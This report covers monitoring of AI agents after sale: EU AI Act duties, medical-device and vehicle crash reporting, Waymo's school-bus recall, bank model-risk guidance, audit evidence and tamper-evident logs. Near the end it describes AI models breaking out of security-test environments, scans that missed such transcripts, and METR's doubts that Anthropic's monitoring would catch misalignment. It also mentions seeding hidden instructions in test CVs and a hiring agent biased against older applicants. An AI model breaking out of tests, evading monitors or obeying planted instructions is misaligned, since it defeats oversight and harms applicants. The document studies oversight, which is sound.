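The hiring agent's provider has to design most of its monitoring from scratch, but companies whose agents diagnose patients, drive cars or assess borrowers can build on older duties. Authorities in those sectors required monitoring long before the AI Act. Their experience also shows where monitoring tends to fail. In November 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued a fix for software that had made its cars drive past stopped school buses, but a year later US authorities were still asking whether the fix had worked.

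### Medical devices in the EU

The clinical agent described earlier reads patient records and proposes a diagnosis. If it is a medical device, its maker must run a post-market surveillance system under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The maker must use the results to keep its assessment of benefits and risks, its instructions and its clinical evidence up to date. For most diagnostic software, it must also write a periodic safety report, at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for the riskier classes IIb and III. The report must include sales figures, an estimate of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. Readers can use these figures to calculate the rate of incidents.

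The time limits for reporting a serious incident resemble those in the AI Act. The maker generally has 15 days, but only 10 days after a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. The definition of a serious incident is broader than the AI Act's because it includes incidents that "might have led" to such harm. If the clinical agent proposes a dangerous diagnosis and a doctor rejects it in time, the maker may still have to report the error. The AI Act doesn't require a similar report when software blocks the hiring agent's attempts to filter applicants by graduation year.

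Device makers must also report trends. Suppose the clinical agent handles 10,000 patients a year and recommends 40 unnecessary CT scans in the first year and 60 in the second. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in only about one comparison in 22. No single scan is a serious incident, but each one exposes a patient to radiation. The maker must report the increase if it could significantly change the balance between the device's benefits and risks. The monitoring plan must set out in advance how the maker will decide whether an increase is statistically significant.

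Article 73 of the AI Act does not require providers to report trends, although such a rule would suit the hiring agent well. A half-point gap between age groups is a trend, and the provider currently has to decide whether it is bad enough to count as a serious incident. Under a trend-reporting rule, the provider could report the gap once the figures were clear, without having to make that judgment.

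Article 72(4), in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the clinical agent's maker add the AI Act's elements to the monitoring system and plan it already has, as long as the result gives an equivalent level of protection. The maker then doesn't need a separate system for each law or have to collect the same data twice, but this doesn't reduce what it has to find out. A device plan may cover how often the diagnosis was right but not whether doctors still question it, how accuracy differs between groups of patients, or how the agent responds to output from another hospital's AI system. The maker would have to add these.

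The two reporting duties overlap less. For AI systems that are medical devices, Article 73(10) limits reports under the AI Act to infringements of fundamental rights obligations, so a misdiagnosis is reported only under the medical device rules.

The option to merge covers products regulated by the laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, where Article 72 does not apply directly. A device maker should check whether the proposal has become law before redesigning its plan.

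### Adverse-event reports in the United States

A US manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days if its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to contribute to one if the malfunction happened again. The limit is five working days if action is needed to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days. The FDA publishes the reports in a searchable database.

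This system captures AI failures poorly. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) examined 429 reports about devices that use AI. Trained reviewers judged that 108 (25%) potentially involved the AI and 173 concerned other problems, but the remaining 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. The reports also omit any failure that went unnoticed or unreported.

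Many AI errors don't look like malfunctions. If a device misses a fracture, the doctor may record a missed fracture without mentioning the device. Gradual decline is even harder to notice. If the device's miss rate rises from 5% to 7%, a doctor who treats 50 fractures a year will see about one extra miss, which the doctor is unlikely to report as a software fault. The manufacturer could find the change by comparing results across hospitals, much as the hiring agent's provider compares shortlists across employers. The devices in the FDA's database are mostly narrow tools, such as image analysers. With an agent that reads records, orders tests and writes notes, a reporter would have to look in more places for the cause of an error.

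In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly with past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked which measurements companies use in real clinical work, what triggers a closer evaluation, how they combine automatic checks with expert review, and how they respond when performance falls. It wanted methods already in use at scale and supported by evidence. NIST's workshops on monitoring had left largely the same questions open a few months earlier.

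The document stated that it was neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025, and a year later the FDA does not appear to have published guidance based on the answers. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes how the agency moved from the idea of a separate pathway for adaptive algorithms towards detailed recommendations for a product's whole life. So far, those recommendations cover planned changes, which companies set out in predetermined change control plans, more precisely than unplanned ones.

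There is even less evidence on agents in hospitals. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026) propose in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* that hospitals keep a central register of agents, assign each one an accountable owner, and cancel an agent's access when they retire it. In their simulations, the full framework reduced incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance. But they assumed the event probabilities and detection rates, so the percentages are weak evidence about real hospitals. The register is still a good idea, because a hospital cannot count an agent's failures if it doesn't know where the agent is running.

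### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A company must report a crash if the automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash caused an injury or a certain amount of property damage. Reports of the most severe crashes are due within five days, and less severe ones go into a monthly report. The company must report even if it hasn't verified the information, and must send an update when it learns more.

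The current version of the order is the third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025. The Department of Transportation still treats it as current in its 2026 application to renew the data collection. The renewal would modify the collection, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, so companies may face a new version. The third amendment narrowed the order for cars that only assist a human driver. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the amendment for no longer requiring reports of crashes in which such a car needs towing but nobody is seriously hurt and no air bag opens.

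NHTSA's published crash counts do not give crashes per mile, which people often cite as the natural measure of a self-driving car's safety. Companies need not tell the agency how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. They can also ask NHTSA to keep the software version confidential, which is the detail an outside analyst would most need to connect a group of crashes to an update.

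The figures can also make careful companies look bad. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. Any public register of failures by AI agents would have the same problem. A provider that logs every tool call will find more faults than a competitor that relies on complaints, and customers may wrongly conclude that its agent is less reliable.

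Outside the United States, many countries apply UN vehicle regulations. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. Once the car is on the road, the manufacturer must monitor safety-relevant incidents caused by the system, manage any safety gaps it finds, and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. This rule can cover a safety gap before it causes a crash, which is an advantage over the US order.

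Regulation No. 157 does not cover robotaxis in cities. In January 2026, a UN expert group approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general, with in-service monitoring and reporting as one of its main parts. The UN's vehicle forum was due to vote on it in June 2026. Manufacturers need to check whether each country applies it, and from what date.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

School buses in the United States flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off, and other drivers must stop and wait. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped for these buses but drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the events up to the recall.

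| Date | What happened | Who noticed or acted |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most cars receive a software release, dated 20 August, that changes how they predict other road users' behaviour | Waymo |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it | Waymo's own monitoring |
| 22 September | A car in Atlanta drives around a bus while children are getting off | News media |
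| October | Engineers examine a rising rate of such events and find the cause | Waymo |
| 17 October | An investigation opens | NHTSA, prompted by a news report |
| 5 to 17 November | All affected cars receive a repair | Waymo |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks Waymo about 19 violations in Austin, Texas | The school district |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles | Waymo |
| 12 January 2026 | Another car passes a bus in Austin | Video evidence |
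| 6 November 2026 | A new inquiry opens into whether the repair was adequate | NHTSA |

The fault came from two parts of the software that each worked acceptably alone. The cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. After the August release changed the cars' predictions, the software could treat a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on. Testing either part alone would probably not have revealed this. The hiring agent's invented March release had a similar fault, since it gave more weight to notes the agent had written earlier.

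Waymo quickly detected the first event, within about a week of the broad release, but took another eight weeks to repair every car. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so it covered roughly 16 million miles between the first known event and the end of the repair.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo would do so. Waymo declined to suspend service and considered its software changes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

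There is a case for that decision, since no collision had resulted from the fault and some passengers would otherwise have travelled with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But a low overall crash rate doesn't excuse a known fault in one situation, just as accurate rankings don't excuse bias against older applicants. Restricting the cars for a few hours on school days until the company had shown that the repair worked would have been a fairly small burden.

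NHTSA opened its investigation because of a news story about one car. The crash-reporting order had not required a report because there was no crash. The agency inferred from the distance the fleet was driving that other incidents were very likely. On 3 December it followed up with detailed questions in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Failing to answer fully could bring a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*.

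Waymo decided on 30 October to send out the repair, but its Safety Board did not decide to conduct a recall until 2 December. Under US recall law, the reporting deadline starts when the manufacturer determines that a safety defect exists, so a company can repair its whole fleet before it formally reports the defect, as Waymo did. The AI Act's deadlines start when a provider becomes aware of a serious incident, which leaves similar room for delay.

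### Whether the repair worked

Five of Austin's 19 violations occurred after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the repair, because the rollout took until 17 November. The total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to Ekbatani (2026) in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

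Austin therefore counted 14 violations between the start of the school year in August and 5 November, and 10 in the next ten weeks, which included the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays. These numbers are too small to calculate the effect of the repair, but violations would not have continued after a complete repair. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations (Education Week, 2026), so the evidence did not depend on Waymo's own records. Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. If any of them happened before the August release, the fault Waymo identified cannot explain them all.

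The incident of 12 January had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, the car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

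The November repair could not have prevented this, because it changed how the car weighed blocking a bus against waiting for it. Monitoring should therefore track the outcome, here any car that passes a stopped school bus, and not only the cause that engineers have just removed. The incident also shows that human approval can fail as a safeguard. The worker in Michigan turned a safe stop into a violation, much as the invented recruiter R-05 approved a filter after four seconds. A company that relies on human answers needs to measure how often they are wrong.

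Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) puts that at almost three-quarters of Waymo's fleet. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. It will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not concluded that the repair failed.

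Waymo replies that it has significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations supports its claim of improvement. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the original fault over about seven weeks. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between March and early November, even if its fleet had not grown. But a citation requires somebody to notice the violation and issue a ticket, so the number could also have fallen because enforcement changed.

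Outsiders cannot settle the question. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that summarises the agency's filing, reports that NHTSA marked the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential. Without the total, it is hard to interpret the claim that most incidents came after the repair, especially since the period after the repair was much longer than the period before it. A fair comparison would need the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in each period. Miles driven are a poor substitute, because a car can drive thousands of miles at night or in July without meeting a stopped school bus. Waymo could probably calculate the rate of incidents per encounter from its own recordings, and NHTSA should ask it to publish the result.

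Few companies could monitor their product more easily than Waymo. It owns every affected car, receives detailed data from each of them and can replace the software remotely. The violation is simple to define, and cameras outside the company's control can record it. Even so, the cause of the later incidents was still under investigation a year after the repair. The hiring agent's provider has less control over its product and a fault that cameras cannot record, so it should expect its first repair to be incomplete.

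Waymo has since relied more on restrictions. When its cars risked driving into flooded roads in 2026, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a repair, according to NHTSA. It restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA recall notice. The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 vehicles. On the same day it filed a second recall because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault it had already repaired.

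These restrictions would also work well for AI agents, because providers can disable a single tool or function. The provider should decide in advance what evidence it will need to restore a popular function, because pressure to restore it will start the day it is disabled.

### Model-risk guidance in finance

Banks monitored statistical models long before they used AI agents. In guidance issued in 2011, US supervisors expected banks to have independent staff validate each model, to compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and to review it at least once a year. If a model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default and 5% do, the bank can see that the model underestimated defaults. Banks can make this comparison for the borrowers they accept because they learn whether those borrowers repay, whereas many AI agents do work that has no equally reliable outcome to check against.

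Even with such guidance, a bank can replace a risk measure whose results are inconvenient. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase's investment office was exceeding its risk limit when the bank approved a new model that cut the office's measured risk by about half. The office later lost about $6 billion. A US Senate investigation then criticised how the bank had approved the model, among other things. The hiring agent's provider faces the same temptation whenever a new test or baseline makes an age gap disappear, so it should run the old and new measurements side by side for a few months.

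Supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates US national banks, keeps validation, monitoring and the comparison of predictions with outcomes. The OCC expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026) gives the same guidance to the banks the Federal Reserve supervises.

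The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the OCC describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. If a bank's lending agent collects documents, obtains a credit score and drafts a refusal, the guidance covers the statistical model behind the score but not the agent, although either could cause a wrong refusal.

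The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell argues that agents are not exempt from supervision, because banks' general risk management expectations still apply to them. That is surely right, but those expectations do not specify what to measure or how often. Supervisors understandably did not want to fix methods for a technology that changes every few months, but as a result, banks have the most detailed advice for their most predictable models. The agencies say they plan to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including agents.

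The guidance contains no duty to report model failures. US banks must notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident has seriously disrupted their operations, and DORA sets comparable duties in the EU. Neither rule requires a report when a lending agent becomes unfair without disrupting operations.

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, warns in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority users meant to give them, and take steps that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to require a person's approval, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it can do. The report creates no new legal requirements and gives no thresholds, but it would point a brokerage firm towards the right records.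 Singapore's financial supervisor went further in November 2025, when it proposed AI risk guidelines that apply to all financial institutions and expressly cover AI agents.

In the EU, Article 72(4) lets financial institutions build the AI Act's monitoring into their existing systems on the same condition as device makers. The option covers only the uses in point 5 of Annex III, such as credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. A bank that built its own hiring agent could not use it, because recruitment is in point 4. A software company that sells a credit-scoring agent to banks could not use it either, because it is not a financial institution. Under Article 26(5), banks that only deploy such a system are treated as meeting their monitoring duty if they follow the governance rules in financial law.

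Financial governance rules mainly protect the institution and its depositors, so a bank will already check whether its model predicts defaults accurately. But an accurate model can still treat some groups of applicants unlawfully. To provide equivalent protection when it merges the systems, the bank must add measurements of bias, human oversight and the other requirements in Section 2 of the AI Act.

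### What general-purpose agents lack

To judge whether a product is getting worse, a monitor needs to count harms and divide the total by the amount of use. An authority checking the result needs both numbers.

| Product | Unit of use | Harm that people can count | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software | Patients examined | Wrong diagnoses, injuries, deaths | Hospitals and the maker; authorities receive incident reports |
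| Robotaxi | Miles, or encounters with a particular hazard | Crashes and traffic violations | The operator; NHTSA receives crash reports and can demand more |
| Credit model | Loan applications | Unexpected defaults, unequal refusals | The bank; supervisors can inspect its records |
| Hiring agent | Job applications | Lost places on shortlists, compared by group | Divided between the provider and employers |
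| General office agent | None that fits every task | Depends on the task | Divided between the vendor and its customers |

The hiring agent does quite well in this comparison. Applications are similar and shortlist places are easy to count, so the provider can calculate a meaningful shortlisting rate. The main disadvantage is that no authority regularly receives the figures.

Mortgage lending shows that such reporting is possible. Under the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, many lenders must report each application with its outcome and the applicant's race, sex and age, and regulators publish much of the data in a form meant to protect privacy. The figures alone don't prove discrimination, because applicants also differ in income and debt, but they let a regulator find lenders to examine more closely. A similar register for recruitment would reveal an age gap across employers even if no provider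 had looked for one. It would also collect a lot of sensitive data, so an authority might start by collecting only totals by age group from providers of hiring systems.

A general office agent is much harder to monitor in this way. It may summarise a memo in one task and delete a customer database in the next, so "failures per 1,000 tasks" would mix trivial errors with disasters. The rate would also fall if customers began to use the agent for easier work. The school-bus case suggests choosing a unit that matches each hazard instead. For a coding agent, the vendor could count unauthorised deletions per 10,000 commands that delete data on a live system. For an agent that sends email, it could count messages to the wrong person per 10,000 messages to outside addresses. An agent's action log already contains most of the information needed for the denominators.

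The count of harms is the weaker half, because an agent's mistakes often leave no crash, injury or default. Waymo's violations became public partly because school buses carry cameras that Waymo does not own. Agents have few such outside observers, but the owners of the websites, calendars and databases they use could play a similar role. A vendor could have its agent identify itself in every request and give those owners an address for reports. The Philadelphia police, who treated the false tip in July as spam, would then have known whom to contact about it.

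## Proving compliance to authorities and auditors

Few outsiders can observe a hiring agent's mistakes, so an authority investigating the agent will depend largely on the provider's records. Under the AI Act, the provider must also demonstrate that its system meets the requirements when an authority makes a reasoned request. A provider that treated applicants fairly but kept no evidence of it could therefore struggle to prove compliance.

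### Records to keep

Article 21 requires the provider to give the authority all the information it needs to judge compliance, and access to the automatic logs under the provider's control. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the main documents for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service.

| Record | What it should show | Minimum period in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including the monitoring plan | What the provider assessed and planned to monitor | 10 years |
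| Quality management documents and declaration of conformity | Who is responsible for what, and the provider's formal statement that the system complies | 10 years |
| Automatic logs | What the agent did | 6 months |
| Threshold decisions | Why the provider chose each limit, and who changed it | No separate period |
| Complaints and appeals | What people reported and how the provider responded | No separate period |
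| Corrective actions | The fault, the repair and the evidence that the repair worked | No separate period |
| Incident files | Dates, cause, people affected and reports sent | No separate period |

Because these periods differ, an authority in 2034 could read a plan from 2028 that commits the provider to weekly checks, after the provider had lawfully deleted every log that might show whether anyone made them. The provider should therefore keep the last four types of record for ten years as well, and remove names once it no longer needs them. It is also unclear when the ten years begin for an online service that changes every month. The safest choice is to count from the last day the provider supplied a given version.

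Providers must investigate serious incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the Act does not specifically require them to report their findings. An authority may therefore have to ask specifically for the incident files.

### Powers and fines

Market surveillance authorities can demand full access to the documentation and to the data the provider used to train, validate and test its system. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other tests and checks or found them insufficient.

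The hiring agent's source code would show the prompts, filters and rules for using tools, but the agent's preference for younger applicants might come from the language model, which belongs to another company. If the authority cannot get the information it needs about that model, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office for help.

Under general product law, authorities can also enter business premises, inspect without notice, and buy samples under a cover identity. These powers suit agents rather well. For example, an inspector could subscribe to the hiring agent as an ordinary employer and submit pairs of applications that differ only in age. The provider would not know which customer was the inspector, so it could not prepare a better-behaved version for the test.

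Authorities can also re-examine a system that its provider classified as not high-risk. This power could matter a lot because the classification is often uncertain. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%. The vendor of a general office agent should therefore keep a record of why it thought its product fell outside the high-risk rules.

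If an authority finds an infringement, it can order a correction, restrict the system or have it withdrawn. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, in some circumstances the authority can also ask other companies to block the API through which customers access the system.

The maximum fine for breaching a provider's main obligations is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, the same as for failing to report an incident. The maximum for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower amount in each case, so one with a turnover of €10 million risks a fine of up to €300,000 for breaching its main obligations and up to €100,000 for giving such information.

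An authority could probably fine a provider that did not monitor its agent at all, even though the original list of breaches that carry these fines does not name Article 72. The list includes the obligations in Article 16, which requires providers to have a quality management system, and that system must contain the monitoring system. The authority would have a harder case against a provider that monitored the wrong things. When setting a fine, authorities must consider how long the infringement lasted, how many people it affected, whether the provider was negligent and what it did to limit the harm, so good records of alarms and repairs can reduce a fine even when they prove the infringement.

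### What each kind of evidence proves

A provider can produce a large file that contains little evidence of whether its monitoring works. The table ranks six kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, by how well they show whether the provider would have noticed if its agent had begun to rank older people unfairly.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedure | The provider has thought about the problem | Whether anyone follows the procedure |
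| Management-system certificate | An auditor found that the company's procedures met a standard and that staff followed them in the cases checked | Whether the procedures find faults in this product |
| Harmonised standard followed | The law presumes compliance with the requirements the standard covers | Whether the measurements and limits suit this agent |
| Records of alarms acted on | Staff respond when the monitoring finds something | How much the monitoring misses |
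| Seeded-fault tests | The share of known faults that the monitoring catches | Faults of a kind that nobody planted |
| Outside examination | Somebody independent has checked the provider's account | Anything the examiner could not see |

The legal ranking is different because a harmonised standard is the only item here that creates a presumption of compliance. A provider with limited money will understandably start there. But the presumption does not settle how good the agent has to be. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the accuracy standard offers metrics and methods but no threshold at which a system is accurate enough to sell. Two providers could therefore follow the standard and choose very different limits.

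A medical device case shows the limits of certification. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the certification body TÜV Rheinland was auditing its quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 the auditors made eight visits, all announced, and never inspected the implants or the company's business records. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the device rules then in force did not generally require certifiers to inspect devices or examine business records, although certifiers had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The EU's current device regulation requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

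The hiring agent's provider assesses its own product, so nobody outside the company has to visit. If the provider voluntarily obtains a certificate, a customer should check the scope printed on it, since a certificate for software development may not cover how the provider monitors the agent after sale.

A provider that has 40 alarms in a year and deals with 38 of them on time has good evidence that its process works. A competitor with no alarms may have a better agent, or it may have set its limits so wide that nothing exceeds them. An auditor cannot tell which from the alarm records.

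The location of a control also matters. Kaptein and colleagues argue that nobody can independently audit, update or enforce safeguards that are part of the agent. An instruction in the agent's prompt not to filter applicants by age is therefore weak evidence of compliance. A rule in the software between the agent and the applicant database is stronger evidence, because an auditor can send that software a forbidden query and see whether it blocks it.

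A record of human approval is weaker evidence of oversight than many companies assume. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act requires providers to design systems that people can oversee, but does not clearly oblige deployers to carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies. The provider can prove that its review screen exists, but showing that recruiters at employer 17 read it requires separate evidence.

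### Seeded-fault tests

A seeded-fault test can check the whole monitoring process by planting known failures, as described earlier for the automatic monitor. For the hiring agent, a tester could add notes such as "prefers recent graduates" to copies of the employers' memories, address invented rejections to the wrong people, or hide instructions in invented CVs. The tester should use only copies and invented applicants, so that the test harms nobody, and should not tell the monitoring team which cases are false.

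The test should check whether staff respond correctly to a flag, as well as whether the software raises one. Suppose the tester plants 20 notes about career stage. The software flags 18 of them, but the product manager searches the other employers' notes, as the plan requires, in only 12 of those cases. The software detects 90% of the planted notes, but only 60% are both detected and followed up as planned. A test like this could have exposed the weakness in the invented case of March 2028, when engineers blocked a bad filter but nobody looked for the note that caused it.

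A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that monitoring works reliably. If the monitoring catches all of ten planted faults, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 74%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that it catches at least 95% of faults of that kind requires 59 planted faults with no misses.

The tester can also plant a statistical shift by removing older applicants from the shortlists in a copy of the totals. With the plan's one-point limit, a planted gap of 1.5 points should trigger the four-weekly alarm about 92% of the time, and a gap of one point half the time. An authority can learn much more from these detection rates than from the limit alone, because it can see how much unfairness could pass unnoticed.

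Planted faults resemble the faults that the tester has thought of. To estimate how many real faults escape, the provider can compare two checks of the same tasks. Suppose reviewers find 40 real faults and the automatic monitor finds 30, of which 24 are the same. The monitor caught 60% of the reviewers' faults. If it caught the same share of all faults, its 30 finds imply a total of about 50. The two checks together found 46, which leaves about four that neither found. This estimate assumes that the checks miss faults independently. If both tend to overlook the same kind of fault, the true number of missed faults is higher.

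### Tamper-evident logs

An authority may reasonably suspect that a provider has edited its records after a complaint. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable by using cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and changing a single letter of the text changes the hash completely. The program calculates each log entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash, so if somebody later changes entry 500, its hash and all later hashes no longer match.

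The provider could still rewrite the log from entry 500 onwards and recalculate all the hashes. To make this detectable, it can send the latest hash to an outside time-stamping service every day. The service learns nothing about the applicants, but anyone can later check whether the log still produces the same hash.

The method still lets the provider delete personal data, as long as the log contains only a hash of each CV and the CV itself is stored elsewhere. The provider should add a secret random value to the CV before hashing it, and delete that value along with the CV. Otherwise, somebody who guessed the CV's contents could use the hash to confirm the guess.

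None of this shows that the log is complete. If the agent sends an email through a connector that writes no log entry, the hash chain will still verify even though the email is missing. The auditor therefore has to compare the log with counts from systems the provider does not control. If employers received 20,000 applications in a week and the log covers 19,400, the provider must explain what happened to the other 600.

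A complete log can also fail if nobody searches all of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and then disclosed the three break-ins mentioned earlier. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January 2026. The company found these transcripts only while assembling material for an outside evaluator.

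Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which a Claude model reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is reassuring, but four incidents are a very small test of detection. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

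### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, was the outside evaluator of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Its reviews show how much an outsider's conclusions can depend on what the company lets them read. The report concerns catastrophic risks from frontier models, which are very different from the risks in recruitment, but the problem of evidence is much the same.

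Anthropic published a redacted version of its Risk Report and kept a fuller one inside the company. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's argument that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reviewers worked only from the internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

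METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to the company's safeguards or training. It thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's agreement therefore offers limited reassurance to anyone who relies on the monitoring, because the models' capabilities are growing.

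The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version did discuss weaknesses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on internal monitoring that covers evaluations of the automated monitoring and important limitations. thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a disclosed instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. But readers cannot judge how the controls performed in cases they never see. A company may have good reasons to withhold such cases, for example if they would help an attacker avoid detection, but the public is then likely to get too favourable an impression.

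For this review, METR read what Anthropic had written about its monitoring but did not check the underlying records, so it could not tell whether the internal report had left anything out.

METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which drew on the private report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor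 of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both "less than two" and "about two" describe that number accurately, but they leave quite different impressions. A hiring agent's provider could similarly report an age gap of 0.97 points only as being below the limit.

Outside reviews can also improve the evidence. In March, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how likely Anthropic's alignment assessment was to detect a problem. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Both times, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text, and METR reviewed the changes.

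The hiring agent's provider can copy the better parts of this arrangement. Its contract should give the auditor access to failures and raw records, and should not let the provider veto the result. If the contract lets the provider remove confidential details, it should also let the auditor disclose that the provider did so and whether the conclusions depend on those details. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes such a statement.

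### Periodic reports or continuing visibility

An audit describes an agent at one time, and the agent may change the following week. In a June progress report, METR (2026) favours periodic assessments of a whole company over checks of one model at release. Gardhouse and colleagues would go further and have authorities maintain "ongoing visibility" into how agents behave in practice. They argue that an agent's risks depend on where customers use it and which tools it can access, and that these change after the sale. The Act relies largely on information that providers submit before the sale, and companies can generally meet their duty to update it by filing periodic reports. An authority may therefore hold a report that was accurate when it arrived but no longer describes the agent.

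The criticism applies to the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers send the AI Office updated reports under the code of practice. The situation is worse than the criticism suggests for the hiring agent, because Article 72 does not require the provider to send its monitoring results to anyone. The market surveillance authority may receive nothing after the provider registers the system, unless there is a serious incident or an authority asks.

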